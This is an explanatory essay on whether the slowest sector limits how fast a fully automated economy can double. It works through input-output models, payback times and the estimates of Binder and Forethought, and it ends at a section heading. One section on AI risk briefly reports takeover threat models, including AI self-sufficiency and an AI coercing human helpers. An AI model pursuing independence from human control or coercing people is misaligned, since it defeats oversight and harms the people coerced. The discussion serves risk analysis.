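# Does the slowest sector set how fast an automated economy can double?

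## What has to grow together, and what "slowest" can mean

In a fully automated economy, robots and AI systems would do all the work that people do now, including making more robots and AI systems. No such economy exists, but researchers study the idea because full automation would remove a long-standing limit on growth. A country can build more factories, but it cannot manufacture the workers to staff them. If machines could do every job, firms could put most of their output back into building more machines, and the economy could expand about as fast as its machines can reproduce themselves. Researchers usually measure that pace by the doubling time, which is how long a stock or a flow takes to double.

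Different machines reproduce at different speeds. Suppose robot factories could double the number of robots in six months, while a power plant takes three years to build. The whole economy could not keep doubling every six months for long, because robots need electricity to work. But it could often double in less than three years, because a hundred plants can be built at the same time if there are enough robots and steel. How fast the economy can double depends on what each sector needs from the others and on what makes the slowest sector slow.

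### The loop

Mines produce iron and copper ore. Smelters and mills turn the ore into metal, and machine makers turn the metal into motors, presses and excavators. Builders use those machines to construct power plants, chip factories ("fabs"), robot plants and new mines. Every step uses electricity, and under full automation every step also uses robots for handling materials and chips for making decisions. Mines therefore need the electricity, robots and chips that their ore helps to produce.

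No single machine in this loop copies itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes machines spread over many factories that make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group. Their arithmetic shows how much this matters. They first imagine humanoid robots that work day and night and do six times the work of a US manual labourer who earns $40,000 a year. Such a robot produces $240,000 of work a year and costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months.

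But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots is to double in one year, someone has to build a second factory that year, and the factory's share of the cost rises tenfold. Building it in weeks instead of the usual one to two years would cost even more. These factory costs lead Davidson and Hadshar to lengthen their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year by assuming that AI makes the planning and engineering nearly free.

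Economists call inputs like robots, steel and electricity complements because more of one is worth little without more of the others. Substitutes can replace each other, as aluminium cable can replace copper cable. When production needs strict complements, output can grow only as fast as all of them can grow together, but producers can replace a scarce input if it has a substitute. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, warn that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Human labour is the obvious candidate as long as some tasks still need people, so most of the models here start by assuming that none do.

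### Growth rates, stocks and flows

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gt*) over a time *t*. It has doubled when e^(*gt*) reaches 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g*.

A continuous growth rate of 0.69 per year means doubling every year, and 0.35 means doubling every two years. At 3% a year, a good rate for a rich country, doubling takes 23 years. Continuous rates are easy to confuse with yearly percentages when growth is fast. An economy with a continuous rate of 1.0 per year doubles in a little over eight months and grows 2.7-fold in a year, whereas one growing 100% a year only doubles in that time.

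The doubling time also depends on what is doubling. Capital means the durable things that production uses, such as factories, machines, power plants and robots. It is a stock, measured at a single moment, whereas yearly production is a flow. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and over 600,000 new installations, up 11%. At those rates, the stock doubles in about eight years and annual installations in under seven. The stock rose by only some 400,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. If annual installations doubled immediately, the stock would still take about five years to double.

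The stock of a new product, by contrast, can double in months because it starts near zero. Forethought cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods that have doubled roughly every two years, and according to Epoch AI, a research institute, the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. All of these grew inside an economy that was growing by a few percent, and they could draw on suppliers far larger than themselves. Their record is therefore poor evidence of how fast the whole automated economy could double. That is a question about balanced growth, in which every sector expands at the same rate and none can rely on spare capacity in another.

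Before growth is balanced, the sectors double at very different times. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, modelled the path from today's US economy in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In his model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities take years because they are already a large part of the economy and need a great deal of capital to expand. Binder concludes that there is no single moment at which "the economy doubles". A doubling time is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what is doubling.

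### Four meanings of "slowest"

Slow recent growth in output is the weakest of the grounds for calling a sector slow, though people often use it. Past growth mostly reflects how much demand for a product rose, and a steel mill with no new customers does not expand. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that extra factories are of little use today because there would be nobody to staff them. Slow growth is evidence about capacity only where output barely rose even though buyers were queuing and paying high prices.

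Other people mean the construction lag, the time between committing materials to new capital and the first output from it. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, according to Part 1 of Binder's series. Nuclear plants are large single facilities and take much longer. But a lag does not by itself cap growth. If a country has 100 power plants and each takes three years to build, it can start 100 more and have twice as many in three years, or start 300 and have four times as many. During the lag, steel, machines and robot hours sit in unfinished plants and produce nothing, and the faster everything else could have been growing, the more output is lost.

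Payback time does limit growth. It is the time a sector's capital takes to produce as much of the sector's output as was used, directly and indirectly, to build that capital. Part 4 of Binder's series gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy from a field of these panels goes into making new ones, the field can grow by at most 10% a day, so it takes about seven days to double. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time. Starting more panels at once does not raise this limit, because there isn't enough energy to make them. Only a change of technique can raise it, such as a thinner panel or a different source of power.

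(Payback in money is another matter. Binder also works out that a $30,000 robot doing the work of somebody on $30 an hour, around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks. That figure compares a price with a wage. It tells an investor how profitable the robot is, and very little about how fast robots can make robots.)

Finally, some inputs have a fixed supply. The advanced solar panels that Binder considers contain cesium. Building 100 terawatts of them would take about 310,000 tonnes of it, but known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes. Exploration may find more, and Binder thinks designs without cesium should be possible, but investment cannot create new cesium. An input like this limits the size of the economy, but it need not slow growth until it runs out. The ultimate limits of this kind may be far off. Forethought roughly estimates that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth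 could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, about thirty doublings from the number built so far.

The four can easily be four different sectors. Take an imaginary economy that runs on solar power:

| Sector | Output growth, past decade | Time to build a plant | Payback time | Can supply expand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | none | 1 year | 19 days | yes |
| Chips | 10% a year | 3 years | 1 month | yes |
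| Solar electricity | 25% a year | 6 months | 19 months | yes |
| Cesium | 3% a year | 1 year | 1 month | no |

The payback times for steel and solar electricity are Binder's estimates for an electrified US economy with current technology, and the other figures are made up. Steel has grown slowest, but its output would rise if orders did. Chip plants take longest to build, so builders have to start many of them early. Cesium doesn't limit growth until the reserves run out, and after that growth depends on finding a replacement. Solar electricity caps the growth rate, even though it grew fastest over the past decade and is the quickest to build. Its payback time is 19 months, so it cannot double in less than about 13 months.

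The three years in the opening example are a construction time, which alone doesn't determine how fast the economy can double. We also need to know how much of the power plants' output, and of every other sector's, goes into building the next power plant.

### Where the question comes from

The economist Robin Hanson built an early model of such an economy in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He took a standard growth model and let computers both complement human workers, by doing other jobs, and replace them, by doing the same ones. With what Hanson called conservative numbers, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines can replace workers, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The model cannot have a slow sector, because Hanson assumed that all capital appears instantly and that every kind of capital takes the same mix of inputs to make.

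Davidson and Hadshar gave the subject its current name, "industrial explosion", in 2025. They mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and they tentatively estimate that full automation would cut this to about one year. One of their two methods compares the value US manufacturing adds each year with the value of its physical capital. The ratio is about one half, which suggests a doubling time of two years before adjustments. They call the work a rough research note, and they end by noting that if one type of capital gets cheaper more slowly than the rest and has no substitute, it could slow everything else down.

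Binder's series addresses that problem by dividing the economy into about 400 industries, using official US data on what each buys from the others, and applying a method that goes back to John von Neumann. Assuming full automation but otherwise present-day techniques, it estimates a doubling time of about a year, which Binder notes agrees with the earlier estimates.

I would not read much into that agreement — or rather, the formulas do not support reading much into it.

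Nearly all of Hanson's acceleration comes from the assumption that computer prices keep halving every two years. If those prices stay constant, growth with machine intelligence in Hanson's equation is about 4.3% a year, no faster than the starting rate. Binder holds technology fixed and gets fast growth from reproduction alone, so the two models reach similar numbers for different reasons. Forethought's estimate is not independent of Binder's, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital.

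### Why the doubling time matters for AI risk

AI systems today depend on people to run the mines, fabs and power plants behind them. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR proposed a milestone for the end of that dependence, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and argued that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency before it could drive humanity extinct. Dependence on human industry is thus a physical barrier to a takeover, and the doubling time helps us estimate how long that barrier could last. Forethought makes the same connection, arguing that many routes to takeover depend on new infrastructure under AI control,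 so a faster industrial explosion would bring the danger sooner.

Suppose an AI population needs 10 million capable robots and factories start by making 10,000 a year. Building them all takes a little over nine years if production doubles every year, about five if it doubles every six months, and about seventeen if it doubles every two years.

Lee doubts that self-sustaining automated growth has begun. Today's humanoid robots have poor hands and break down often, and many jobs have a last 1% that needs a person on the spot, such as at a particular mine in Chile. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficiency is 50 years, while Cotra thinks it will more likely than not come within ten. Cotra also points out that the need for human workers could stop holding AI back earlier than expected. An AI that needs only a few thousand people might coerce them or find willing helpers, and a superintelligent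 system might design tiny self-replicating machines and bypass conventional industry altogether. The doubling time of factories and power plants would not limit growth through such machines.

The doubling time also affects the balance of power between states. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start will produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

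### The steps of an estimate

1. Combine the sectors, on the assumption that each needs the others' products in fixed proportions, and find the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together.
2. Fill in the proportions from national industrial accounts.
3. Find the sector that limits the result, with energy and minerals as the main suspects.
4. Let producers replace one input with another.
5. Decide how much replacement is realistic.
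6. Add the time it takes to build things, chip factories above all.
7. Start from the economy that exists, with its actual mix of industries, and work out how long the first doublings take.

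## Combining sectors that need each other in fixed proportions

Imagine an economy with a single product, a general-purpose machine that can copy itself. A workshop with 100 of these machines makes 80 new ones a year. It uses up 20 of the new machines as parts and tools during the year, and another 10 replace machines that have worn out. The remaining 50 add to the stock, which therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

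The same numbers give the workshop a payback time of two years. Only 50 of every 80 machines it makes add to the stock, so adding 100 takes 160 machines' worth of production, or two years' output. The growth rate, 0.5, is 1 divided by the payback time.

A real economy has hundreds of sectors that buy from one another, but the calculation requires the same facts about each: what it uses up, how much capital it needs per unit of output, and how fast that capital wears out. A steel mill uses up ore, coal and electricity, and its capital consists of furnaces, cranes and buildings. With fixed proportions, the amount of each needed per ton of steel never changes, so making twice as much steel takes twice as much of everything, and more cranes cannot make up for missing ore.

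### Von Neumann and Leontief

The mathematician John von Neumann presented the general method at a Princeton seminar in 1932. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), the English translation of this work, describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others over one period. A lathe goes into a process as an input and comes out as an output, one period older. The model accounts for wear by counting lathes of different ages as different goods. It handles construction lags the same way, by treating a half-built power plant as a different good from a finished one.

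For any mix of processes, we can divide the amount of each good that the economy makes by the amount it uses. If it makes 1.5 tonnes of steel for every tonne it uses, there is enough steel for growth of 50% per period. The good with the lowest ratio limits how fast that mix can grow, and the others pile up. But the economy can change its mix, and it can grow fastest with the one whose lowest ratio is highest. The HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, a guide to the model, describes the search for this mix as a game in which a producer tries to maximise growth while competition tries to minimise profit. Von Neumann proved that the game has a solution, and that the greatest possible growth factor equals the lowest interest factor at which no process makes a profit.

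The proof assumes that doubling a process's inputs doubles its outputs, that everything beyond the workers' necessities goes back into production, and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. The assumption about labour was far-fetched as a description of the 1930s. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, point out that the model is close to the thinking of classical economists such as David Ricardo, for whom the workforce grew along with capital. Full automation would make the labour assumption nearly true, because robots and computers are products like any other. Without full automation, an economy can't sustain the growth rates in this section once workers run short.

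Natural resources are different. In an 1814 letter quoted by Kurz and Salvadori, Ricardo wrote that profits would never fall if every increase in capital came with a fresh piece of fertile land. An automated economy would similarly need new supplies of ore and sunlight with each increase in capital.

Von Neumann's model isolates one feature of production, which is that industries make goods from one another's goods. *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2004) emphasises that von Neumann did not offer it as a description of a working economy.

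The economist Wassily Leontief developed a version that is easier to fill with data, in which every product has exactly one recipe. Von Neumann allowed several, so coal plants and solar plants could both make electricity and the economy could choose between them. His model therefore allows some substitution, but only by switching between fixed recipes, whereas the CES functions in many later models let one input replace another gradually. Von Neumann seems to have played down substitution deliberately. Kurz and Salvadori report the economist Nicholas Kaldor's recollection that von Neumann thought the prevailing theory put too much emphasis on substitution and too little on how industries expand together.

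### The balance equation

If nobody consumes anything, other sectors use up some of a sector's yearly output, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. Let *x* be the list of all sectors' yearly outputs. Let *A*, *D* and *B* be tables that show, respectively, the current inputs, the yearly wear on capital and the capital stock needed for one unit of each sector's yearly output.

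Producing *x* takes a capital stock of *Bx*, so producing more takes additional capital equal to *B* times the increase in output, as Watkins, in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*, sets out. In balanced growth every output rises at the same rate *g*, and the increase per year is *gx*. The balance is therefore

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

For the workshop, the equation is 80 = 20 + 10 + 0.5 × 100. Binder uses the same equation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with about 400 sectors instead of one.

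The equation allows growth to continue at the same rate forever, unlike Robert Solow's standard growth model. In Solow's model, the number of workers doesn't depend on investment, so each additional machine adds less output and growth from investment alone fades. Kurz and Salvadori (1998), in *The Dynamic Leontief Model and the Theory of Endogenous Growth*, show that Leontief's model avoids this because the economy can produce every input. They compare it to a one-product model in which output is always the same multiple of capital. In that model, reinvesting 60% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital gives 60% of the maximum growth rate.

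Leontief himself called these equations "too rigid a tool" for projecting how an actual economy develops. They leave no room for idle factories, so if the starting mix is wrong they can produce nonsense such as negative output. Von Neumann's version handles idle capacity by letting the economy make more of a good than it uses. For both, the maximum growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of sectors. (The turnpike theorem covers the route there from a different mix.)

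### The payback matrix

Suppose builders want to add enough capacity to make one more tonne of steel a year. They need a certain amount of furnace, crane and building. Making those uses up steel and electricity, and making that steel and electricity uses up more of both. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the total is finite.

The payback matrix *T* collects these totals. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of sector *i*'s output that goes, directly and indirectly, into building the capital that sector *j* needs to produce one unit a year. The diagonal entries, where *i* = *j*, are the sectors' own payback times.

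Take an imaginary economy with two sectors, energy and machines, and measure both in dollars at constant prices. Its payback matrix is:

| Output required | For $1 a year of new energy capacity | For $1 a year of new machine capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Machines | $1.00 | $0.30 |

Building a power plant that makes $1 of energy a year takes $0.20 of energy, so energy's own payback time is 0.2 years. For machines it is 0.3 years. The other two entries, the cross terms, are the energy that goes into machine factories and the machines that go into power plants.

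Say this economy makes $100 of energy and $100 of machines a year. Duplicating all its capital would take $70 of energy and $130 of machines, which is 0.7 years of energy output but 1.3 years of machine output. Machines therefore limit growth to 1/1.3, or about 77% a year, and some of the power plants stand idle.

Suppose the economy now makes $100 of energy and $152 of machines a year. Copying all its capital takes $96 of energy and $146 of machines, which is 0.96 years' output of each, so neither runs out first. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 1/0.96, or about 1.04 per year.

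For most mixes, the list of what it takes to copy the economy has different proportions from the list of what the economy makes. Here there is exactly one mix for which the proportions match, and then a single number, 0.96 years, relates the two lists. It is the payback time of the economy as a whole. Mathematicians call this number the largest eigenvalue of *T* and often write it as *λ*. (This matrix has another eigenvalue, but it belongs to a mix with a negative amount of one product.) In symbols,

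*Tx* = *λx*, and the maximum growth rate is *g* = 1/*λ*.

This is the balance equation in another form. Moving current inputs and wear to the left-hand side gives (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracketed matrix gives *x* = *gTx*, with *T* = (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*. The inverse adds up the output needed from suppliers, their suppliers, and so on.

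Kogelschatz, in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, derives the growth rate in the same way, with wear included in *A*. For a quick check, the paper also gives the rule that the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix lies between its smallest and largest column sums. The columns here add up to 1.2 and 0.8, so the growth rate must lie between 0.83 and 1.25.

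### Why the slowest sector gives a limit and not an estimate

No sector in the loop can grow faster than 1 divided by its own payback time. Suppose a sector makes *x* units a year and has a payback time of *p*. To grow at a rate *g*, it must use *pgx* of those units each year to build its own new capacity. It cannot use more than *x*, so *g* cannot be more than 1/*p*. The sector with the longest payback time therefore has the tightest limit.

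Growth could reach this limit only if all of the sector's output went into its own expansion. Some of it has to go into the expansion of other sectors, so growth is usually lower. To be exact,

growth rate = share of a sector's output that goes into its own expansion ÷ its own payback time.

In the example, 31% of machine output goes into new machine factories and the other 69% goes into power plants. The growth rate is 1.04, which is about 0.31/0.3. If all the machine output could go into machine factories, the rate would be 3.3.

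How far growth falls short of the limit depends on how much the sectors differ. The table compares this economy (case A) with another (case B), in which energy takes much longer to pay back and machines pay back faster. The cross terms are $1.00 and $0.50 in both cases, so their product stays at 0.5.

| | Case A | Case B | Case B with energy's payback time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy's own payback time | 0.2 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
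| Machines' own payback time | 0.3 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| Limit from the slower sector | 3.3 a year | 0.63 a year | 1.25 a year |
| Maximum growth rate | 1.04 a year | 0.53 a year | 0.81 a year |
| Doubling time | 8 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Share of the slower sector's output that goes into its own expansion | 31% | 85% | 65% |

Readers can check the two-sector growth rates with one equation: (*λ* − energy's payback time) × (*λ* − machines' payback time) = the product of the cross terms. For case A, this gives 0.759 × 0.659 = 0.5. The product of the cross terms does not depend on the units for energy and machines, so it is convenient to hold constant.

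In case A, the slower sector on its own would allow the economy to double in two and a half months, but doubling actually takes eight. Most of the delay comes from the loop between the sectors, in which machine factories need energy and power plants need machines. Even if both sectors' own payback times were zero, this loop would keep *λ* at the square root of 0.5, or 0.71 years. Both sectors' own payback times are much shorter than that, so halving the machines' payback time from 0.3 to 0.15 years raises growth only from 1.04 to 1.13. Halving the amount of machinery in a power plant, without changing either sector's own payback time, would raise it to 1.33.

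Case B comes much closer to the usual idea of a bottleneck. Energy's payback time of 1.6 years is more than twice the loop's 0.71 years, and growth of 0.53 is not far below the limit of 0.63. Halving energy's payback time raises growth by about half, to 0.81, rather than doubling it. Power plants now take half as much energy to build, but the machine factories grow faster and use a larger share of the energy supply, so the share left for new power plants drops from 85% to 65%.

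The slowest sector nearly sets the pace only when it is far slower than the loops through the other sectors. How much slower it must be depends on the accuracy required. With these cross terms and a machine payback time of 0.1 years, the simple limit comes within 5% of the true growth rate only when energy's own payback time reaches about 3.1 years, over four times the loop's.

Halving one entry and holding the others constant is a little artificial, because a better design of power plant would probably save machines as well as energy. If it halved both, growth in case B would rise to 0.94. That is still less than double, because machine factories would take as much to build as before.

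### How reinvestment changes the mix

The slow sector's share of the economy isn't fixed either. If power plants take a lot of resources to reproduce, the economy ends up with more of them. With the cross terms above, energy makes up 40% of output in the best mix for case A and 64% in the best mix for case B.

Suppose an economy has case B's techniques but starts with case A's mix, $100 of energy and $152 of machines a year. It could at first use all its energy to build power plants. Energy output would then grow at 0.63 a year, compared with the 0.42 that energy would allow if both sectors had to expand at the same rate from the starting mix. Meanwhile, the economy would build no new machine factories and would initially run the existing ones at about 40% of capacity. When energy approaches 64% of total capacity, building machine factories becomes worthwhile again. After the adjustment both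 sectors can grow at 0.53 a year, so energy, the slower sector, grows faster during the transition than in the long run.

A planner could direct output this way, and prices would encourage the same allocation. In von Neumann's model, a good in surplus has a price of zero, and nobody uses a process that makes a loss. In the example, machines are in surplus while energy is scarce and expensive, so investors earn the most by building power plants. Actual prices adjust more slowly and rarely fall to zero, but investors still tend to put money where output is scarce.

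Past growth rates appear nowhere in this calculation. *A*, *B* and *D* describe how to make things, and *T* follows from them.

### Sectors outside the loop

Some sectors have no effect on the maximum growth rate. Restaurants buy steel and electricity, but a steel mill run by robots doesn't buy restaurant meals. Binder argues in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that an economy growing as fast as possible does not invest in consumer goods, because they are not inputs to manufacturing.

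The formula can still understate growth if it includes a sector that the others don't need. Suppose we add racehorses to case A, and that breeding them takes energy, machines and other racehorses, with an own payback time of five years. The largest eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix is 5, so the formula gives a growth rate of 0.2 a year. That is correct if the number of racehorses has to keep up with everything else. But producing energy and machines doesn't take racehorses, so those two sectors can still grow at 1.04 a year. If power plants did need racehorses, the slower rate would be unavoidable.

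It therefore matters which sectors supply which. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an online lecture, calls a group of goods independent if the economy can make all of them without using any good from outside the group. Energy and machines form such a group here. Von Neumann ruled out the problem by assuming that every process uses or makes at least a trace of every good.

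Real input-output tables do not meet that condition. *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution* (Szyld, 1985) showed that balanced growth is still possible if each sector depends on all the others for current inputs or for capital. Otherwise, whether it is possible depends on how fast groups of sectors could grow in isolation. A practical way to estimate maximum growth is to find the group of sectors that supply one another and leave out any that only consume their output.

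### Common errors

A sector's past growth can be low for lack of customers, so it is a mistake to take the lowest past growth rate of any sector as the limit on the whole economy. If energy output has risen by 2% a year, that rate implies a doubling time of 35 years, even for an economy with the techniques of case A, which could double in eight months.

Taking the lowest of the limits from payback times is much better, because it gives at least a true upper limit. Presenting that limit as an estimate is an error. In case A, the limit is more than three times too high.

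Averaging the sectors' growth rates also fails. In case B, energy alone would allow growth of 0.63 a year and machines alone would allow 10. The average is 5.3, which is ten times the true rate and far above what energy permits. Weighting the average by the size of each sector still gives about 4. Both averages are too high because fast sectors cannot compensate for slow ones when production needs both.

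Leaving out a sector that belongs in the loop is harder to notice. It amounts to assuming that the sector's products are free, so it can never make the estimate too low. If machines were left out, case A would appear to grow at 5 a year. In a study of full automation, the robots and computers that replace workers are the most likely to be left out, because existing national accounts record that work as wages. A partial model is still useful if its result is labeled an upper limit. Kogelschatz notes that merging sectors usually changes the calculated growth rate too, because one average recipe replaces several different ones.

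Data errors also affect the result, and errors in the capital data matter relatively more when growth is fast. Kogelschatz cites a formula by András Bródy for how the growth rate responds to small changes in the tables when there is no separate consumption. At a growth rate of 3% a year, an error in the table of current inputs has about 30 times the effect of an equal error in the table of capital. Bródy welcomed this because capital is much harder to measure. But the ratio is 1 divided by the growth rate, so at the 0.53 a year of case B it falls to about 2. An estimate for a fast-growing automated economy therefore depends heavily on the capital data, which Kogelschatz describes as hardly available even for Germany.

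## Estimating the growth rate from national industrial accounts

### One ratio for all of manufacturing

The quickest estimate of the doubling time treats manufacturing as a single sector, like the workshop with one kind of machine. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value that US manufacturing added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with its physical capital of $5.4 trillion. (They write "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, which must be a slip. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026), puts manufacturing's value added that year at about $2.3 trillion in 2017 prices.) Value added is what remains of firms' sales after they pay other firms for materials and services. If all of it consisted of new factories and machines, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has.

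The two-year figure is a payback time, so it leaves out what new factories produce before the two years are over. With that output included, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubling takes only 1.4 years. The figure also leaves out wear. If capital wears out at 9% a year, growth drops to 0.39 a year and doubling takes 1.8 years, so the two omissions nearly cancel.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. They treat the time it takes to build factories as a small correction. Counting all value added as new capital also treats labour as free. Robots would cost something, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to make up for that. The largest adjustment is for management. They think the doubling time might fall by a factor of two to four if superhumanly capable AI systems managed every machine, which brings the estimate down to a year or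 less. This factor is a judgement about AI managers that do not exist yet, and without it the estimate would still be about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate is that a robot earns back its cost in five months, or in one to two years once the cost of new factories is included. A similar calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) subtracts $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and maintenance, and still gives a robot an annual return of 200%, so that it pays for itself in under six months. The paper adds that the number of robots could at first grow even faster, since such returns would attract outside investment. But that investment buys steel and machines made by the rest of the economy, so the boost ends once the robot economy is most of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar give the robot estimate less weight than the ratio. Each method gives them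 a doubling time of about one year, but their appendix closes by expecting initial doubling times of "a few years".

Neither method can reveal a bottleneck. The ratio counts all manufacturing output as if it could be used to build more factories, including consumer goods such as breakfast cereal. Nondurable goods such as food, fuel and paper made up nearly half of US manufacturing's value added in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*. Some of these goods, such as chemicals and fuel, do go into building factories, but cereal doesn't. The ratio also leaves out capital that manufacturers depend on but do not own. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts private businesses' fixed assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022, and manufacturing's $5.4 trillion is about a sixth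 of that. The rest includes power plants, mines and railways, so the ratio would be the same even if electricity were the slowest sector.

### Filling in the tables

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 US sectors in place of the single ratio. To solve the balance equation, Binder needed separate tables of current inputs, capital and wear.

Current inputs were the easiest to estimate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a table of how many dollars of each product every industry buys. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives the amount of that product used per dollar of output. The 398 sectors are the categories that the BEA tracks both as a product and as an industry. The figures are from 2017 because the Census Bureau surveys businesses only every five years, and the BEA then takes years to assemble the tables.

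The capital table took more work. Official accounts give the total value of equipment and structures for about 70 broad industries, and a separate set splits each industry's capital into about 60 types, such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses. Binder assigned each type to the sector that makes it, so an industry's trucks counted as demand for truck makers' output, and its warehouses as demand for builders' output. These accounts cover only private capital, but factories also need roads and water. Binder therefore added $4.9 trillion of highways, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public power plants and lines, which raised the total capital stock from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. Binder divided the roads among industries according to how much transport they buy.

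For wear, Binder used official depreciation rates, which are typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. These rates probably overstate wear because they also include obsolescence, such as the value a working computer loses when a better one comes out. Obsolescence doesn't occur in a model with frozen technology.

If labour is free and machines run as much as they do now, these three tables imply a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year, at which the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

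### How many hours the machines run

Most factories stand idle for much of the week. If a steel mill ran twice as many hours, it would need half as much capital per tonne of annual output, but just as much ore and electricity per tonne. Binder therefore repeated the calculation assuming factories were used more heavily, mainly with data from a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers.

At "full production", plants keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle during them, and growth rises to 0.77. At "emergency" use, plants run day and night as they might in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance and tool changes, and growth reaches 0.85. The theoretical limit is 168 hours a week with no pauses, which gives growth of 1.38 and a doubling time of six months. Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between emergency use and the theoretical limit, because robots could change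 tools faster than people do but furnaces would still have to cool.

Longer hours help some sectors much more than others. In Binder's data, construction equipment runs 40 hours a week and mines run 46, while power plants and other utilities already run the equivalent of 140. Running all 168 hours of the week would let the same construction equipment do 4.2 times as much work, but would raise the output of utilities by only a fifth. Round-the-clock operation therefore makes electricity a tighter constraint relative to everything else.

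(Machines that run longer may also wear out sooner. Binder assumes that they don't, because buildings and pipelines corrode at much the same rate whether or not anyone uses them. If all wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be 0.025 lower at emergency use and 0.09 lower at 168 hours.)

### Paying for the workers

The calculation so far assumes that supplying labour uses none of the economy's output. An automated economy would have to build its workers, so Binder added a sector that makes robot bodies and a sector that runs data centres.

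Each robot body costs $30,000 in the central case. It works around the clock and replaces about four full-time employees who cost $70,000 a year each, so an industry needs about ten cents' worth of robots for every dollar it now spends each year on physical labour. The recipe for a robot is a blend of the recipes for existing products: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Binder used the capital of a car plant for the factory that assembles robots.

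Robots and automated office work both need computing. To estimate how much, Binder used a 2020 figure from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who thought a million billion calculations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips can do about thirty times that. People work only some 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server running continuously could replace about 130 of them. The server costs $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking brings the total to $425,000. That is about five cents of data-centre investment for each dollar of yearly wages replaced.

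With these costs included, growth at emergency use falls only from 0.85 to 0.79. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the output is heavy industry. Construction's share rises from 4.7% today to 19.5%, machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals' from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Binder also tested costs ten times as high, with $300,000 robots and ten times as much computing for each worker replaced:

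| Plant use | Growth with free labour | Central costs | Tenfold costs | Doubling time at tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 1.0 year |

These figures do not support Binder's claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a tenfold increase in costs would have no significant effect on the growth rate. At emergency use, growth drops by more than two-fifths. The central costs add only about 0.1 years to the whole economy's payback time, which is 1.18 years with free labour, but ten times those costs adds a full year. The broader conclusion still holds, because the economy would still double every year or two.

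The estimate of computing needs could be off by more than a factor of ten, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a hundred times the central figure, a server would replace only 1.3 people. Binder assumes that a server rents for about $140,000 a year, so the computing for one worker would cost over $100,000, compared with a wage of $70,000. Firms would have little reason to replace workers, and the premise of cheap full automation would fail before the growth rate mattered. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, but does not expect them to stay high for long, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

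### From 0.85 to 0.59

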